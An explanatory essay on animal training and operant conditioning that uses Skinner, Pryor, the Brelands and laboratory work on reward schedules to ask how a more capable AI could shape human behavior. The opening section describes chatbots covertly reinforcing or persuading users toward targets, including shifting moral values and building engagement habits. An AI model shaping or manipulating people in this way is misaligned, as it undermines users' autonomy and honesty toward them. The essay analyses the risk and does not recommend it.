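# What animal training shows about how a more capable AI could shape human behavior

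## Training a less capable animal, and why it is compared with AI

Reward training changes an animal's behavior by controlling what follows its actions. The animal does not need to know that the training has a goal. Some writers on AI worry that a system able to predict people better than they can predict it could change human behavior in the same way.

In 1951 the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *How to Teach Animals*, gave readers of *Scientific American* a first experiment to try at home. Using scraps of food and a "cricket", a toy that clicks, the reader trains a hungry dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose, without touching, talking to or coaxing the dog. At first any movement earns a click and a scrap. Later the dog must turn toward the cupboard to earn them, then step nearer, then bring its nose close to the handle. Skinner wrote that this usually takes no more than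 five minutes, even for a beginner, and that the dog does not have to be particularly smart. The dog never has to work out that the goal is to touch the handle, because it repeats what has just brought it food.

Skinner's five-minute figure was a confident guess. In *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Gail Peterson concludes that Skinner had probably never trained a dog when he wrote the article. A writer for *LOOK* magazine doubted the figure, brought Skinner a young Dalmatian named Agnes, and asked him to make her run up the wall. Skinner succeeded in 20 minutes, using cubes of beef as food and the photographer's flash in place of the click. Peterson attributes some of this speed to luck, because Dalmatians jump readily and the stripes that Skinner had taped to the wall to judge the height of the dog's head also gave Agnes something to jump at. The case shows that the method can work fast,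 but one dog of a favorable breed is little evidence of how long a typical dog would take.

### The vocabulary of operant conditioning

Psychologists call this operant conditioning, a kind of learning in which an action becomes more or less frequent because of what follows it. The step-by-step procedure with the cupboard is shaping, which means rewarding actions that resemble a target action and requiring a closer match as the learner improves.

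A reinforcer is any consequence that makes the action before it more frequent, such as the scrap of food. The everyday word is "reward", but a reward is a reinforcer only if it has this effect. Karen Pryor, a former dolphin trainer, points out in her popular training manual *Don't Shoot the Dog* that food does not reinforce an animal that is full. Relief can also be a reinforcer. When a driver fastens the seat belt to stop the warning buzzer, the silence makes the driver more likely to fasten it next time.

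A punisher is a consequence that makes the action before it less frequent. When Skinner taught pigeons to tell playing cards apart, a peck at the wrong suit brought half a minute of darkness, and the pigeons quickly stopped making that mistake. Pryor, however, thinks punishers stop what the learner is doing at that moment but have no predictable effect afterward. For example, a baby whose mother slaps its hand away from an electric socket may well try again.

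The contingency is the rule that links an action to its consequence. The pigeons got grain for pecking at a diamond but not for pecking at a club. Behavior can come to fit the rule without anyone stating it, and the result can mislead an onlooker. Skinner noted that the same procedure, used with two cards printed PECK and DON'T PECK, produces a pigeon that appears to read.

Extinction is the decline of a learned action once it is no longer rewarded. Before teaching the dog a second trick, the reader stops rewarding it for touching the cupboard handle and waits for the dog to stop touching it.

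The click is a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that reinforces because the trainer has paired it with something the learner wants. Trainers need one because food rarely reaches a dog across a room within a second, and Skinner estimated that even a one-second delay destroys much of a reinforcer's effect. Pryor's main human example is money, which people have learned to connect with practically everything else they want. Pryor also thought early teaching software was effective partly because a computer's timing is perfect.

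### From dogs to people

Skinner extended the method to people in the same article. He wrote that if someone flashes a table lamp whenever a baby lifts its hand, the baby will soon lift its hand often. For older children and adults, he singled out attention, approval and affection as important reinforcers, and warned that all this is "just as easily misused" as used. He also noted that the trainer has to create a want, or let one persist, and then sometimes withhold what would satisfy it, which is likely to stir up emotions that the science of the time could not control.

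Pryor is bolder, and promises on the contents page methods for changing a bad-tempered boss or a teacher who scolds, "without their knowing what you've done". Pryor advises against telling the person, who may rebel at once on learning of the plan. Pryor also suspects that programs for training oneself often fail because the subject always knows what the trainer is doing. This is a practitioner's testimony, based on cases that Pryor saw or heard about. It is good evidence of what trainers believe about people, but only weak evidence that they are right, because nothing shows what the boss or teacher would have done otherwise.

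### What makes a trainer more capable

A trainer can predict a learner's behavior better than the learner can predict the trainer's, and the trainer controls something the learner wants. "More capable" here means having these two advantages, not greater general intelligence.

A party exercise that Pryor calls the Training Game shows this. One player leaves the room while the others choose an action. When the player comes back, no one may talk, and the player hears a whistle for each movement toward that action. Pryor and a colleague played it with Ronald Schusterman, a psychologist who trained many animals in his research and had announced that he could not be trained. They soon had him walking around the room with his hands clenched behind his back for up to a minute at a time. Nothing in the story suggests that they were cleverer than Schusterman, but unlike him, they knew the chosen action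 and had the whistle.

Either advantage can exist without the other. Skinner describes a busy mother who answers her child only when it raises its voice. She gets used to the new volume, so the next call has to be louder, and the child grows steadily more annoying. The mother controls something the child wants, her attention, but doesn't realize she is using it to train the child. Conversely, a company that could forecast a stranger's every purchase would still have no way to train that person if it had nothing to give or withhold.

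AI systems plausibly have some of each. On modeling, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *What worries me about AI* (2018) that the data companies collect could in theory yield psychological profiles more predictive than a person's own introspection. Chatbots add conversation to that data. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists what a system with memory can record and adapt to: the topics a user pursues or avoids, the phrasings they accept or ask the system to redo, how long they stay, and when they leave. Users also model the chatbot, learning which requests work and how to get around its limits, so a chatbot's advantage in modeling has to be shown in each case.

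As for control, *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) describes people who form deep emotional bonds with companion apps such as Replika, which offer immediate social connection without the conflict of human relationships. Skinner named attention and affection as reinforcers, but a companion that is equally warm whatever its user does is not using that warmth to train the user.

### When an influence counts as training

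Plenty of things change behavior. A working test for calling one of them training has three conditions:

- The consequences depend on what the person does.
- The requirement for getting the reward moves toward a target.
- Some person or optimization process holds that target.

An optimization process is a procedure, such as a learning algorithm, that keeps adjusting its output to raise a score. It doesn't need a wish or a plan, because the score is its target. The test also doesn't measure whether the influence is good. The cupboard experiment passes, and so does a tennis lesson the pupil has paid for.

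Persuading people with reasons is different from shaping their behavior with rewards. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations moved people's moral values in a chosen direction, and the change persisted. One explanation the paper offers is that the chatbot tailored its arguments with unusual precision. If that is correct, the chatbot used its advantage in modeling people and did not need control over rewards, since the content of the arguments changed people's values, not a reward for agreeing. A chatbot could easily do both in a real conversation by arguing for a view and praising each step the user took toward it.

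Deception changes behavior by creating a false belief. A false storm warning can keep a walker at home without any reward for staying in. A trainer may also deceive, for instance about the purpose of an exercise, but the lie and the reward are separate ways of influencing behavior.

Ordinary habits form through reward, but without a trainer. As a student, Pryor chewed pencils during exams because good ideas had sometimes come to her while she had a pencil in her mouth. The chewing did not produce the ideas, and nobody was gradually requiring more of her before she got the reward.

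The mother in Skinner's example is a harder case. She responds only when the child calls loudly enough, and the loudness required goes up. Skinner remarks that she behaves as if someone had assigned her to teach the child to be annoying. Nobody had, so the test excludes her, even though the child's behavior would look carefully shaped to someone who watched only the child. An algorithm that promotes whatever keeps users longest may resemble her, in that no engineer chose the habits it produces. Unlike her, though, it has a target, because its adjustments favor whatever raises a measured quantity.

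Of two recent papers on AI and user behavior, the second comes closer to describing shaping. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes "positive reinforcement cycles" in which each validating reply encourages the next message, and in which the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations strengthens the user's sense of being understood. Here a reward follows an act, and continued use is a plausible target, but the paper doesn't describe a requirement that rises, so its account fits a strong habit better than it fits shaping. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey, covers systems that detect lapses of attention or signs of agitation and respond with reinforcement or a changed task, to guide users toward "desired behavioral outcomes" that somebody has set. If the system also asks more of users as they improve, it trains them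 in the full sense, possibly to their benefit. The survey raises the concern that people will come to rely on the prompts unless the system gradually withdraws them.

### Four kinds of awareness

A person can be aware of training in four ways. They may notice the reward, know which behavior earns it, notice that their own behavior has changed, or know that someone intends the change. Being aware in one way does not guarantee being aware in the others. Schusterman could hear the whistle and knew that his colleagues meant to train him, but according to Pryor, he was unaware that they had trained him to clench his fists.

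A laboratory study distinguishes the four more clearly. Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959), in *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects without Their Observation of the Response*, attached electrodes to the left hands of volunteers who were listening to music, then played a loud hum over it. Whenever the meter registered a certain thumb twitch, too small to see, an experimenter switched the hum off for 15 seconds or delayed its return. Three of the volunteers, who believed the study was about noise and body tension, began to twitch more often. They noticed the reward, because they could hear the hum stop, but in interviews afterward all three thought they had had no influence over the noise and seemed astounded to learn otherwise. The evidence is limited in some ways, since equipment faults, stray signals and fidgeting spoiled the records of 12 of the 24 volunteers, and a thumb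 twitch is very different from a purchase or a vote. But the three clear cases are enough to show that a person can notice a reward without knowing what earns it.

People can miss the reward as well. *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* recounts how the psychologist Joel Greenspoon got people to say more plural nouns by murmuring "mmm-hmmm" after each one, though they could report neither the murmur nor the change in their speech. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) found across a wider body of research that people are sometimes unaware of what influenced them (the reward), of their own response (the changed behavior), or of the link between the two (the contingency). Introspection can never reveal the trainer's intention, because that is a fact about the trainer rather than the person being trained.

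Psychologists have long disagreed about how often people learn without awareness. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, quotes the psychologist William Brewer, who argued in 1974 that higher mental processes produce conditioning in people, not the other way around. According to the association, psychology has since come to accept that a good deal of behavior is controlled outside awareness. Behavior analysts have a stake in that conclusion, so the experiments on conversation are better evidence for it than the field's account of its own history.

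### The comparison with AI

In comparisons between animal training and AI, the human is usually the trainer. In Scientific American's *How Understanding Animals Can Help Us Maximize Artificial Intelligence*, a former animal trainer compares training an AI system to teaching a dog to sit, and warns engineers about accidental signals, such as an oven buzzer that happens to sound with every command.

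Chollet's essay reversed the comparison by describing an AI that shapes people, though it did not discuss animals. As *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs* summarizes it, an advanced algorithm could hijack a person's beliefs and behavior if it could both perceive their mental state and act on it in a continuous loop. Pryor describes training in nearly the same terms, as a loop in which an event at one end changes events at the other. Chollet was reasoning about what such a loop would make possible and reported no actual case.

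Little work has addressed the question directly since, so the case has to be assembled from several fields, each of which lacks something another provides. Animal trainers work across a real difference in understanding, but their learners belong to other species. Hefferline and colleagues conditioned people without their knowledge, though only for about an hour and with a human controlling the procedure. A simulation can give an artificial trainer any advantage its designer chooses, but the person being trained is also simulated. Research on chatbots and feeds deals with real systems and their users, and the main difficulty there is usually finding out what target, if any, the system has.

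## What animal trainers report about shaping and cues

### Shaping step by step

Before a trainer can use a click to shape a dog's behavior, the dog has to learn to connect the click with food. In Skinner's instructions, the trainer tosses a hungry dog one or two pieces of food a minute at most, each so small that 30 or 40 of them barely reduce its hunger. Once the dog eats them readily, the trainer clicks just before each toss, without reaching for the food first, because the dog could learn to watch the hand instead. The dog soon begins to beg. A click then would reward the begging, so the trainer clicks only when the dog has turned away. The click is ready for use when the dog turns at the sound and goes straight to where the food lands.

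Trainers do this because even a second's delay matters. In that time a dog that has turned toward the cupboard can turn away again, and the food then rewards turning away. The behavior analyst Rosales-Ruiz (2007), in *Teaching Dogs the Clicker Way*, describes how Skinner dealt with the same problem in his rat experiments of the 1930s. Skinner first taught the rats to approach the food tray at the sound of the dispenser, then put a lever in the cage. When a rat pressed the lever, the sound followed at once, and often a single reward was enough to keep the rat pressing.

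Once the click is established, the trainer can start the cupboard exercise. After a few clicks for turning toward the cupboard, the dog faces it most of the time. The trainer then clicks when the dog moves nearer, and the dog is close to the cupboard within perhaps a minute or two.

Each stage of shaping depends on natural variation in behavior. Pryor gives the example of a chicken learning to turn in circles. If every step to the left earns food, the chicken goes left often, sometimes only a little and sometimes through a quarter of a circle. The trainer then rewards only the quarter circles. Some turns will now come closer to half a circle, and the trainer makes half a circle the next requirement.

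The hardest decision is when to ask the animal for more. If Skinner's reader withholds the reward too long, waiting for the dog to come nearer, the dog may stop facing the cupboard and have to be taught that step again. Pryor's example is a horse that clears two-foot jumps, sometimes with a foot to spare. The trainer can safely raise some of the jumps to two and a half feet. Raising them all to three feet is risky because the horse doesn't yet clear that height regularly. It may start to balk or knock the jumps down, and such habits take a long time to undo. When a trained behavior breaks down, Pryor advises going quickly through the whole sequence again from its easiest step.

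Going too slowly also causes problems. An animal repeats what gets it a reward, so a dog that still gets food for facing the cupboard has no reason to walk over to it. Each scrap it eats for the old step also leaves it less hungry, and so less motivated to learn the next one. Pryor advises planning every step in advance, so that the trainer knows what to ask for next if the animal suddenly improves. She also advises working on one feature of an act at a time, and relaxing the old requirements for a while when adding a new one.

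Rosales-Ruiz blames errors on the teaching, not the learner. He attributes them to a badly designed program, moving too fast, or a missing skill that the animal needed first. A long wait without reward is a sign that the trainer should redesign the steps. This is good discipline for a trainer, but it is hard to test as a theory, because after any failure someone can say that a better program would have worked.

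People can shape behavior without meaning to. To teach a dog to hold its head high, Skinner has the trainer pick a line on the far wall, click whenever the head rises above it, and then pick a higher line. He describes a busy mother who, in the same way but without intending to, gradually raises the volume her child must reach before she responds. The child's tone changes too, because an unpleasant note gets her attention sooner. Skinner's remedy is for her to respond to most calls that are acceptable in volume and tone, and never to the annoying ones. He offers no measurements, so the example shows how unintended shaping could happen but not how often it does.

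### Cue control

Shaping trains an animal to perform an act often, in the hope of a reward. Cue control adds a signal, so that the animal performs the act only when the signal is present. People likewise answer a telephone only when it rings, and a phone notification can become a cue in the same way.

Pryor teaches the act first and the cue afterward, since a dog can't make sense of a command for something it has not learned to do. Once the dog sits often, the trainer says "Sit" and clicks the next sit. The trainer then lets a sit or two go by without the word and without a click, and says "Sit" again. Pryor counts the cue as fully learned only when four conditions hold:

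- The dog sits immediately whenever it hears "Sit".
- It never sits during the session without hearing the word.
- It does not sit in response to a different cue, such as "Lie down".
- It does nothing else in response to "Sit", such as lying down or jumping up to lick the trainer's face.

In Pryor's view, an owner who stops at the first condition has done only half the job. Meeting the second is a separate task, because the owner must extinguish sits that occur without the cue.

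Trainers can also shape how fast an animal responds to a cue. At Sea Life Park in Hawaii, where Pryor was head dolphin trainer, six spinner dolphins at first took 15 to 20 seconds to finish their leaps after an underwater sound. The trainers timed them with a stopwatch, gave fish only for leaps within a set interval, and kept shortening the interval. In the end all six were in the air within two and a half seconds. Pryor once overheard a man in the audience tell his companions that only electric shocks could produce such a response.

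An animal only has to recognize a learned cue, so a trainer can make the cue smaller and smaller until no onlooker notices it. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *IQ Zoo*, a raccoon named Rufus at a tourist attraction in Hot Springs would drop a small basketball through a hoop and count his baskets, going for his reward only after the fourth. Preston Higgins, who presented the shows in 1961, gives a different explanation in a comment on the entry. The guide put a hand on his hip, and after every basket Rufus looked to see whether it was still there. When Rufus reached the number the audience had chosen, the guide let the hand drop.

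People sometimes give cues without knowing it. Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 20th century, seemed to do arithmetic by pawing out the answers. A psychologist found that when nobody in the room knew the answer, Hans went on pawing indefinitely. Hans's cue to stop was a tiny lift of the questioner's head, which people could hardly suppress even when they tried.

Trainers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a cue that has no effect. Pryor was convinced that two porpoises were jumping at her hand signal, until a visiting scientist with a stopwatch told her that they jumped every 29 seconds, with or without it. She had signaled so regularly that they had learned the interval. A trainer can therefore be sincerely wrong about what controls an animal. In both cases it took an outsider to find the error, one by removing the suspected cue and the other by timing the jumps.

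### Chains of behavior

A cue that reliably leads to a reward becomes a conditioned reinforcer, so it can reward whatever the animal did just before it. Pryor's example is the school bell for recess, which is a cue to go out and play. If the bell rang only when the classroom was quiet, it would also reward quiet.

This lets a trainer link many acts into a chain and give food or praise only at the end. In one obedience exercise, a dog jumps a hurdle, picks up a dumbbell, jumps back and sits in front of its owner. The owner does not have to give a command for each part, because the sight of the dumbbell is the cue to pick it up and the sight of the hurdle is the cue to jump back.

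Pryor teaches chains of behavior from the end backward, so that the animal always moves from a part it is still learning to a part it knows well. Owners who start teaching Frisbee by throwing the disc often end up with a dog that catches it but never brings it back. Pryor teaches the return first, indoors, with an old sock. If a chain breaks down, she looks for a step the animal never properly learned or a cue it does not recognize before concluding that the animal is stubborn.

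The trainer, as well as the animal, can limit how long a chain gets. Skinner reported that pigeons, chickens, cats and small dogs had learned to play tunes of four or five notes on a toy piano. For longer tunes, the rules for what to reward become too complicated for an amateur to apply by hand. In the laboratory, Skinner and his colleagues used equipment to give rewards consistently and without impatience.

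### Poisoned cues

Pryor noticed that dogs trained with both rewards and corrections were reluctant to work, while dogs trained with rewards alone were eager. She used the term "poisoned cue" for a signal that has led to both rewards and corrections.

Murrey (2007), in *The Effects of Combining Positive and Negative Reinforcement During Training*, tested the idea on her own toy poodle, Zephyr. Over 29 pairs of short sessions, he learned to walk to her on two cue words. After "ven", progress toward her earned a click and a piece of hot dog. After "punir", he could earn the same reward, but if he failed to come, she first pulled him into place by the leash. He soon made no errors with "ven". With "punir", he came on six to ten of every ten trials and more often wagged his tail low, although by then Murrey rarely had to tug.

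The tugs then stopped, and "punir" led only to food. The difference between the two words still lasted through three more experiments in which Zephyr learned new acts. He was slower and less accurate with "punir", and he added movements that brought no reward.

The leash had also begun to disrupt his training. When Murrey put it on him for "ven" sessions, his responses never rose above 4.6 a minute, and at first he sat or lay down until time ran out. After she took it off, he made between 7 and 10.5 a minute. Yet the same leash did not seem to trouble him in another room before a walk. Removing it from the "punir" sessions improved his mood but not his accuracy. He recovered almost completely only when Murrey also replaced "punir" with "ven".

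Murrey changed the leash and the word at different times, so her thesis can separate their effects, at least in the one dog she studied. As the only trainer, she gave every cue herself and knew which was which, so the dog may have been responding to her posture, as the horse Clever Hans did with his questioners. She also never tested tugs without food, so her results can't show whether mixing rewards with corrections is worse than corrections alone.

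An older experiment by Hearst and Sidman, which Murrey describes, bears on that question. Their rats could earn milk by pressing one lever but sometimes got a shock for it, and a second lever switched off both the milk and the shock. At least three of eight rats regularly switched them off. Those rats used the second lever much less when the experimenters removed the shock, and also when they removed the milk but kept the shock. The rats seem to have avoided the combination more than the shock alone.

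A cue can become unpleasant for an animal even if the trainer never corrects the animal. *Identifying and Resolving End of Session Cues in Substance Detection Canine Training* discusses dogs that search for substances by smell and give a trained signal when they find one. If the last find always means going back to the vehicle or kennel, a dog may smell the target and choose not to signal so that the search continues. This is a proposed explanation for a drop in performance, and a trainer who saw only the missed finds could easily blame a poor sense of smell.

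### The Brelands' successes and failures

In this literature, the largest test of these methods outside the laboratory was a business. According to Peterson, Skinner first shaped an animal by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. One of the students, Keller Breland, was so impressed that he gave up a promising career in psychology for "the commercial production of behavior", as Skinner recalls in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*.

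Breland and his wife Marian trained animals for advertising, television and tourist attractions. Time's *I.Q. Zoo* reported that their school in Arkansas had trained more than 5,000 animals, and that 250 of them were on the road for the food company General Mills. Visitors to the Brelands' own zoo paid 5 to 25 cents a play. People had to design the training, but once the animals had learned their acts, most of the exhibits needed little or no human help because an automatic feeder delivered the rewards that kept the behavior going.

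*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes training failures by the Brelands, who had by then trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. For one display, they wanted a raccoon to put coins into a piggy bank. The raccoon quickly learned to pick up a coin but was reluctant to let go of it. He rubbed it against the inside of the container, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it in. When the Brelands required two coins, he spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the container. The rubbing got worse even though it never earned him food, and the Brelands abandoned the display.

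Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, with one food reward for every four or five coins. At first they ran back and forth eagerly. After weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. The Brelands suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough and made them hungrier, but the behavior only grew stronger. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins some six feet, too slow to earn enough food for the day.

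Chickens learned to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide so that a customer could take it. This worked while the capsules lay still. Once the capsules rolled down the slide, at least a fifth of the chickens began to grab them, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor. Some did this with more than half of their capsules, although it got them no food.

In each case, the act that took over was part of how the species gets or prepares its food. Raccoons rub and wash things, which may help them remove the shell from a crayfish. Pigs root, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. The Brelands called this pattern instinctive drift and described it as "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". More hunger made the problem worse because, although it made food more rewarding, it also strengthened the natural ways of getting food that competed with the trained act.

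The Brelands made their living by showing that conditioning works, which makes their admission more credible. However, they picked their examples more or less at random from a larger number and seldom say what share of animals failed. A trainer who agrees with Rosales-Ruiz could reply that better programs would have succeeded. Rufus, a raccoon who regularly let go of an object for food, is some support for this. But the pigs had mastered their task and did it well for weeks before their performance broke down, which is hard to blame on steps that were too large. Keller Breland had assured Time that a trainer need only keep an act within the known limits of the species, but with the pigs he and his wife found a limit they had not known about.

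### What a trainer's power rests on

Much of a trainer's power comes from conditions that exist before training starts, most obviously hunger. Skinner's dog keeps touching the cupboard handle only while it is hungry, so he suggests training it just before dinner. Other wants can replace hunger. Trainers at Sea World give killer whales scratches, toys and attention in an unpredictable mix, and can run whole shows almost without fish, though the whales still get their food at the end of the day.

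A reward works less well when the animal can get something better elsewhere. Pryor describes a girl whose dog would not come back on country walks, apparently because it preferred running free to anything she offered. The girl began to make an enormous fuss of the dog whenever it came up to her unasked, and after that it came when she called. A dolphin has fewer alternatives. It can swim away from its trainer, who has no leash, but it can't leave the pool, and the trainer has the fish.

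A closed setting also keeps out things that would compete with training. In one of the Brelands' exhibits, a caged hen pulled a loop to swing a small bat, and got food if the ball reached the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage for photographs, well-trained hens jumped onto the field and chased the ball in every direction, although they had never been able to reach it before. The Brelands had to put the cage back, because it had kept the hens off the field, which a visitor would have credited to training.

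Finally, a trainer has to know the species. After 14 years of training animals, Breland and Breland concluded that nobody can adequately predict or control a species' behavior without knowing its instincts, its evolutionary history and its place in nature. Keller Breland told *Time* that dogs will work for praise but cats won't. *Positive Reinforcement Training in Captive Wild Mammals* (Gragnanello, Paranhos da Costa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and found similar differences. Bornean orangutans preferred gestures to words, for instance, and ring-tailed lemurs, vervet monkeys and bottlenose dolphins could become stressed when trainers separated them from their companions.

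Knowing the species helps a trainer predict what an animal will do. The trainer can control the animal because it is hungry, caged and can get food only from the trainer. Few adults depend on one source for anything as completely as a caged hen depends on its feeder.

### How animals resist

Animals often protest when a reward stops. A dolphin once soaked Pryor from head to foot because an act that used to earn a fish no longer did. The University of Hawaii researcher Michael Walker found that if tuna went unrewarded for more than 45 seconds while learning a cue, they became so upset that they jumped out of the tank.

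Pryor thinks such outbursts are most likely just before an animal grasps what a cue means. An animal that has been responding better and better suddenly stops responding altogether because, she thinks, it has noticed the signal and is attending to it instead of performing the act. She reports seeing this dip in Walker's data on tuna, which is some evidence for the pattern but not for her explanation. She also suspects that angry reactions to her talks at scientific meetings are outbursts of the same kind, but this interpretation would allow her to count disagreement as a sign that she is right.

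Some animals refuse to work. The Brelands had hamsters that stopped after four or five rewards. *Working across species down on the farm* reports that Howard Liddell, who studied neurosis in farm animals at Cornell University, replaced the pig with the goat because the pig had become too dangerous to work with. He conceded that the pig "proved to be our master".

Resistance can also change what the trainer does, which makes it counter-control. *A Reexamination of the Relationship between Training Practices and Welfare* describes a common case in which an animal pulls on its leash, the handler tugs back, and the animal walks quietly for a few moments. The quiet rewards the handler for tugging. As the animal gets used to the tugs, the handler has to pull harder for the same effect. Without intending to, the animal raises the requirement on the handler, much as the mother in Skinner's example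 raised it on her child.

Pryor gives a gentler example. If she says "Come" whenever she sees her cat on the mantelpiece, and rewards it for coming, the cat will soon spend its time there, because it has learned that this makes her say "Come".

Harsh methods can be effective, at least for stopping a behavior. *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* summarizes an experiment by Salgirli and colleagues in which 42 police dogs had to stay at heel while a decoy tried to lure them away. An hour after training, an electric collar had worked on 39 of the dogs and a pinch collar on 32. The researchers also tried a signal that meant the dog was about to lose a reward, but 38 of the dogs never learned to respond to it. The signal worked on three of the four dogs they could test.

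This counts against Pryor's belief that punishers have no predictable effect after the moment has passed, although an hour is a short time. The experiment provides little evidence about training with rewards, because the third method also relied on something the dog disliked, the loss of a toy. The dogs vocalized more with the electric collar, but more of them held their ears back with the pinch collar, so which collar distressed them more depends on the measure.

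Comparisons between "reward-based" and harsher training also need care because reward-based training can include punishment. *Improving dog training methods*, a design for a study of the two approaches, bars trainers in the reward group from tugging or shouting but lets them punish a dog by withholding something it wants. Shaping itself depends on withholding food, so even the kindest trainer causes some frustration. Rosales-Ruiz wants trainers to minimize it by making the steps small enough that rewards keep coming.

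The evidence that reward training causes animals little stress is encouraging but thin. Gragnanello and colleagues found 17 studies of the training's effects, and only eight measured stress hormones. Levels fell during training in wolves and gorillas, stayed about the same in bonobos and Sumatran orangutans, and rose before falling in jaguars. Gragnanello and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because the samples were so small. They also treat voluntary participation as a sign that animals often find training beneficial. That may be true, but a zoo animal may volunteer because it has little else to do.

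### What trainers can learn from their own cases

Trainers can easily demonstrate that training works. A shop-window display proves that they can teach a hen to play baseball, and thousands of performing animals leave little doubt that the method works across many species.

Failures are harder to count because animals that do not learn do not appear in shows. *Strepsirrhine Primate Training Programs in North American Institutions*, a survey of institutions that train lemurs and their relatives, found that 58 had challenges and 11 had none. These figures give a rough idea of how common difficulties are, but they are not a failure rate, because a challenge may be anything from a shy animal to a complete failure.

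It is hardest to establish why a training method worked. A working trainer changes the food, the timing and the steps together, and once the animal performs, has little reason to find out which change mattered. *What's in a Click?*, a review of research on clickers and similar signals, describes training as traditionally a craft that mixes evidence with personal experience, history and superstition. Trainers have told Pryor that dolphins prefer people to wear white and that bears don't like women. A trainer who always wears white at the pool won't find out whether the color matters. Formal studies have not fully solved the problem either. Gragnanello and colleagues note that only 12 of the 46 studies they reviewed mention filming the sessions, and that researchers have paid little attention to how the trainer influences the results.

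A performance can look perfect to an audience even when the training behind it failed. The Brelands wanted chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of them scratched at it, and the longer they had to wait, the more persistently they scratched. The Brelands changed their plan, had each chicken start a four-note tune by pulling a loop, and exhibited the result as a dancing chicken. In a three-hour working day, one bird might make over 10,000 scratches that did nothing to earn its food. At 78, Chrystie Nyg wrote "Perfect every time" in a comment to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas about the act of a dancing chicken she had watched outside a Little Rock grocery store as a child in the 1950s.

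## Laboratory experiments on reward schedules

A laboratory researcher, unlike a working trainer, can keep the food and the action the same and vary only the reward schedule, the rule for which instances of the action earn a reward and when. Skinner began studying schedules one Saturday afternoon when he was running out of the food pellets he made for his rats and asked himself why he had to reward every lever press. He started rewarding only the first press after each minute had passed, and was amazed that the rats pressed more.

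*Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) reports experiments with about 70,000 hours of recordings, mostly of pigeons pecking a small disk for grain. Ferster and Skinner usually tested each schedule on only two birds, and they used no statistics because the effects were large enough to see on a graph. They kept the birds hungry, typically at about 80% of the weight a bird reaches when it can eat freely. Their evidence is strong for patterns that recur in many birds, but weak for comparisons that depend on a single pair of birds.

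### Four schedules and the behavior they produce

A ratio schedule counts acts, while an interval schedule measures time. Either can be fixed or can vary unpredictably around an average.

| Schedule | Which act earns the reward | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | The last of a set number of acts | Pay for every tenth shirt sewn |
| Variable ratio | The last of a number of acts that changes each time | A slot machine |
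| Fixed interval | The first act after a set time | Checking a cake that needs 30 minutes |
| Variable interval | The first act after a time that changes each time | Checking for a reply to a letter |

On a fixed-ratio schedule, a pigeon pauses after eating, then pecks at full speed until the next reward. When each reward took 60 pecks, a well-practiced bird usually started again within seconds. At 120 pecks it sometimes waited ten minutes, but it still started at full speed.

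According to Ferster and Skinner, the bird pauses because a peck just after a reward never earns food, so the food itself becomes a signal that pecking is useless for now. One of their birds showed that fatigue is a poor explanation. Under one signal it had to make 275 pecks for each reward, and under another it needed only one peck after five minutes had passed. It stopped for about 80 minutes under the first signal. When the signal changed, it made more than 300 pecks in five minutes, enough to have earned a reward under the first signal.

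A fixed interval also produces a pause after food, but the bird then pecks gradually faster as the interval nears its end. Nearly all this pecking is unnecessary, since one peck at the right moment would earn the same grain. On a variable interval, a peck may earn grain at almost any time, and the bird pecks at a fairly steady, moderate rate. With an average interval of about three minutes, several birds settled at around one peck a second.

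Variable-ratio schedules can produce much faster pecking. One bird kept up about four pecks a second when it had to peck an average of 110 times per reward. When the average was 360, another bird reached about seven pecks a second in its best sessions, but a second bird on that schedule never sustained a high rate and pecked in bursts separated by pauses of 10 to 70 seconds.

Varying the number of pecks required for each reward affects a bird's behavior even when the average stays the same. Ferster and Skinner switched a bird from a variable ratio averaging 360 pecks per reward to a fixed ratio of 360. By the third session it was pausing after most rewards, and in the last 70 minutes it made only 250 pecks. When they restored the variable ratio, the longer pauses disappeared. Under the variable ratio, the first peck after a reward might bring another, so the bird had a reason to keep pecking.

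The reason ratios produce faster pecking than intervals is less obvious. On a ratio, faster pecking brings food sooner, so the birds might peck faster because they get more food. To test this, Ferster and Skinner wired two boxes together. Both birds began on the same variable-interval schedule, pecking at similar rates. The first bird then moved to a variable-ratio schedule, and each reward it earned made one available for the second bird's next peck. The two now got food equally often, but only the first could get it sooner by pecking faster. By the fourth session, the first bird was making two to three pecks a second, and the second slightly less than one.

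Ferster and Skinner's explanation is that the two schedules reward different patterns of pecking. On an interval schedule, the clock keeps running while a bird rests, so a peck after a long pause is especially likely to be rewarded. On a ratio schedule, resting doesn't bring the reward any closer, and the reward tends to arrive in the middle of a burst of pecks. Results from a second pair of birds gave weaker support. The bird on the ratio schedule almost stopped pecking, and after Ferster and Skinner retrained it, its overall rate was about the same as its partner's.

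### Thinning the rewards

Trainers usually reward every act until the animal has learned it, then gradually make rewards rarer, a process they call thinning. They don't start with rare rewards because, as *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* notes, animals learn more slowly when only some of their responses are rewarded. Nor can they go straight from rewarding every act to rewarding one in several hundred, because the animal would stop performing the act before it got another reward.

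Ferster and Skinner found that a hungry pigeon could usually move directly from a reward for every peck to a reward for every 50 or 60 pecks. When raising the requirement further, they watched for long pauses and slow pecking. If either appeared, they lowered the requirement until the bird pecked steadily, about three times a second. Then they raised it by five or ten pecks, kept it there for several sessions, and lowered it again for a while if the pauses or slow pecking returned. Pryor gives the same advice about raising a horse's jumps.

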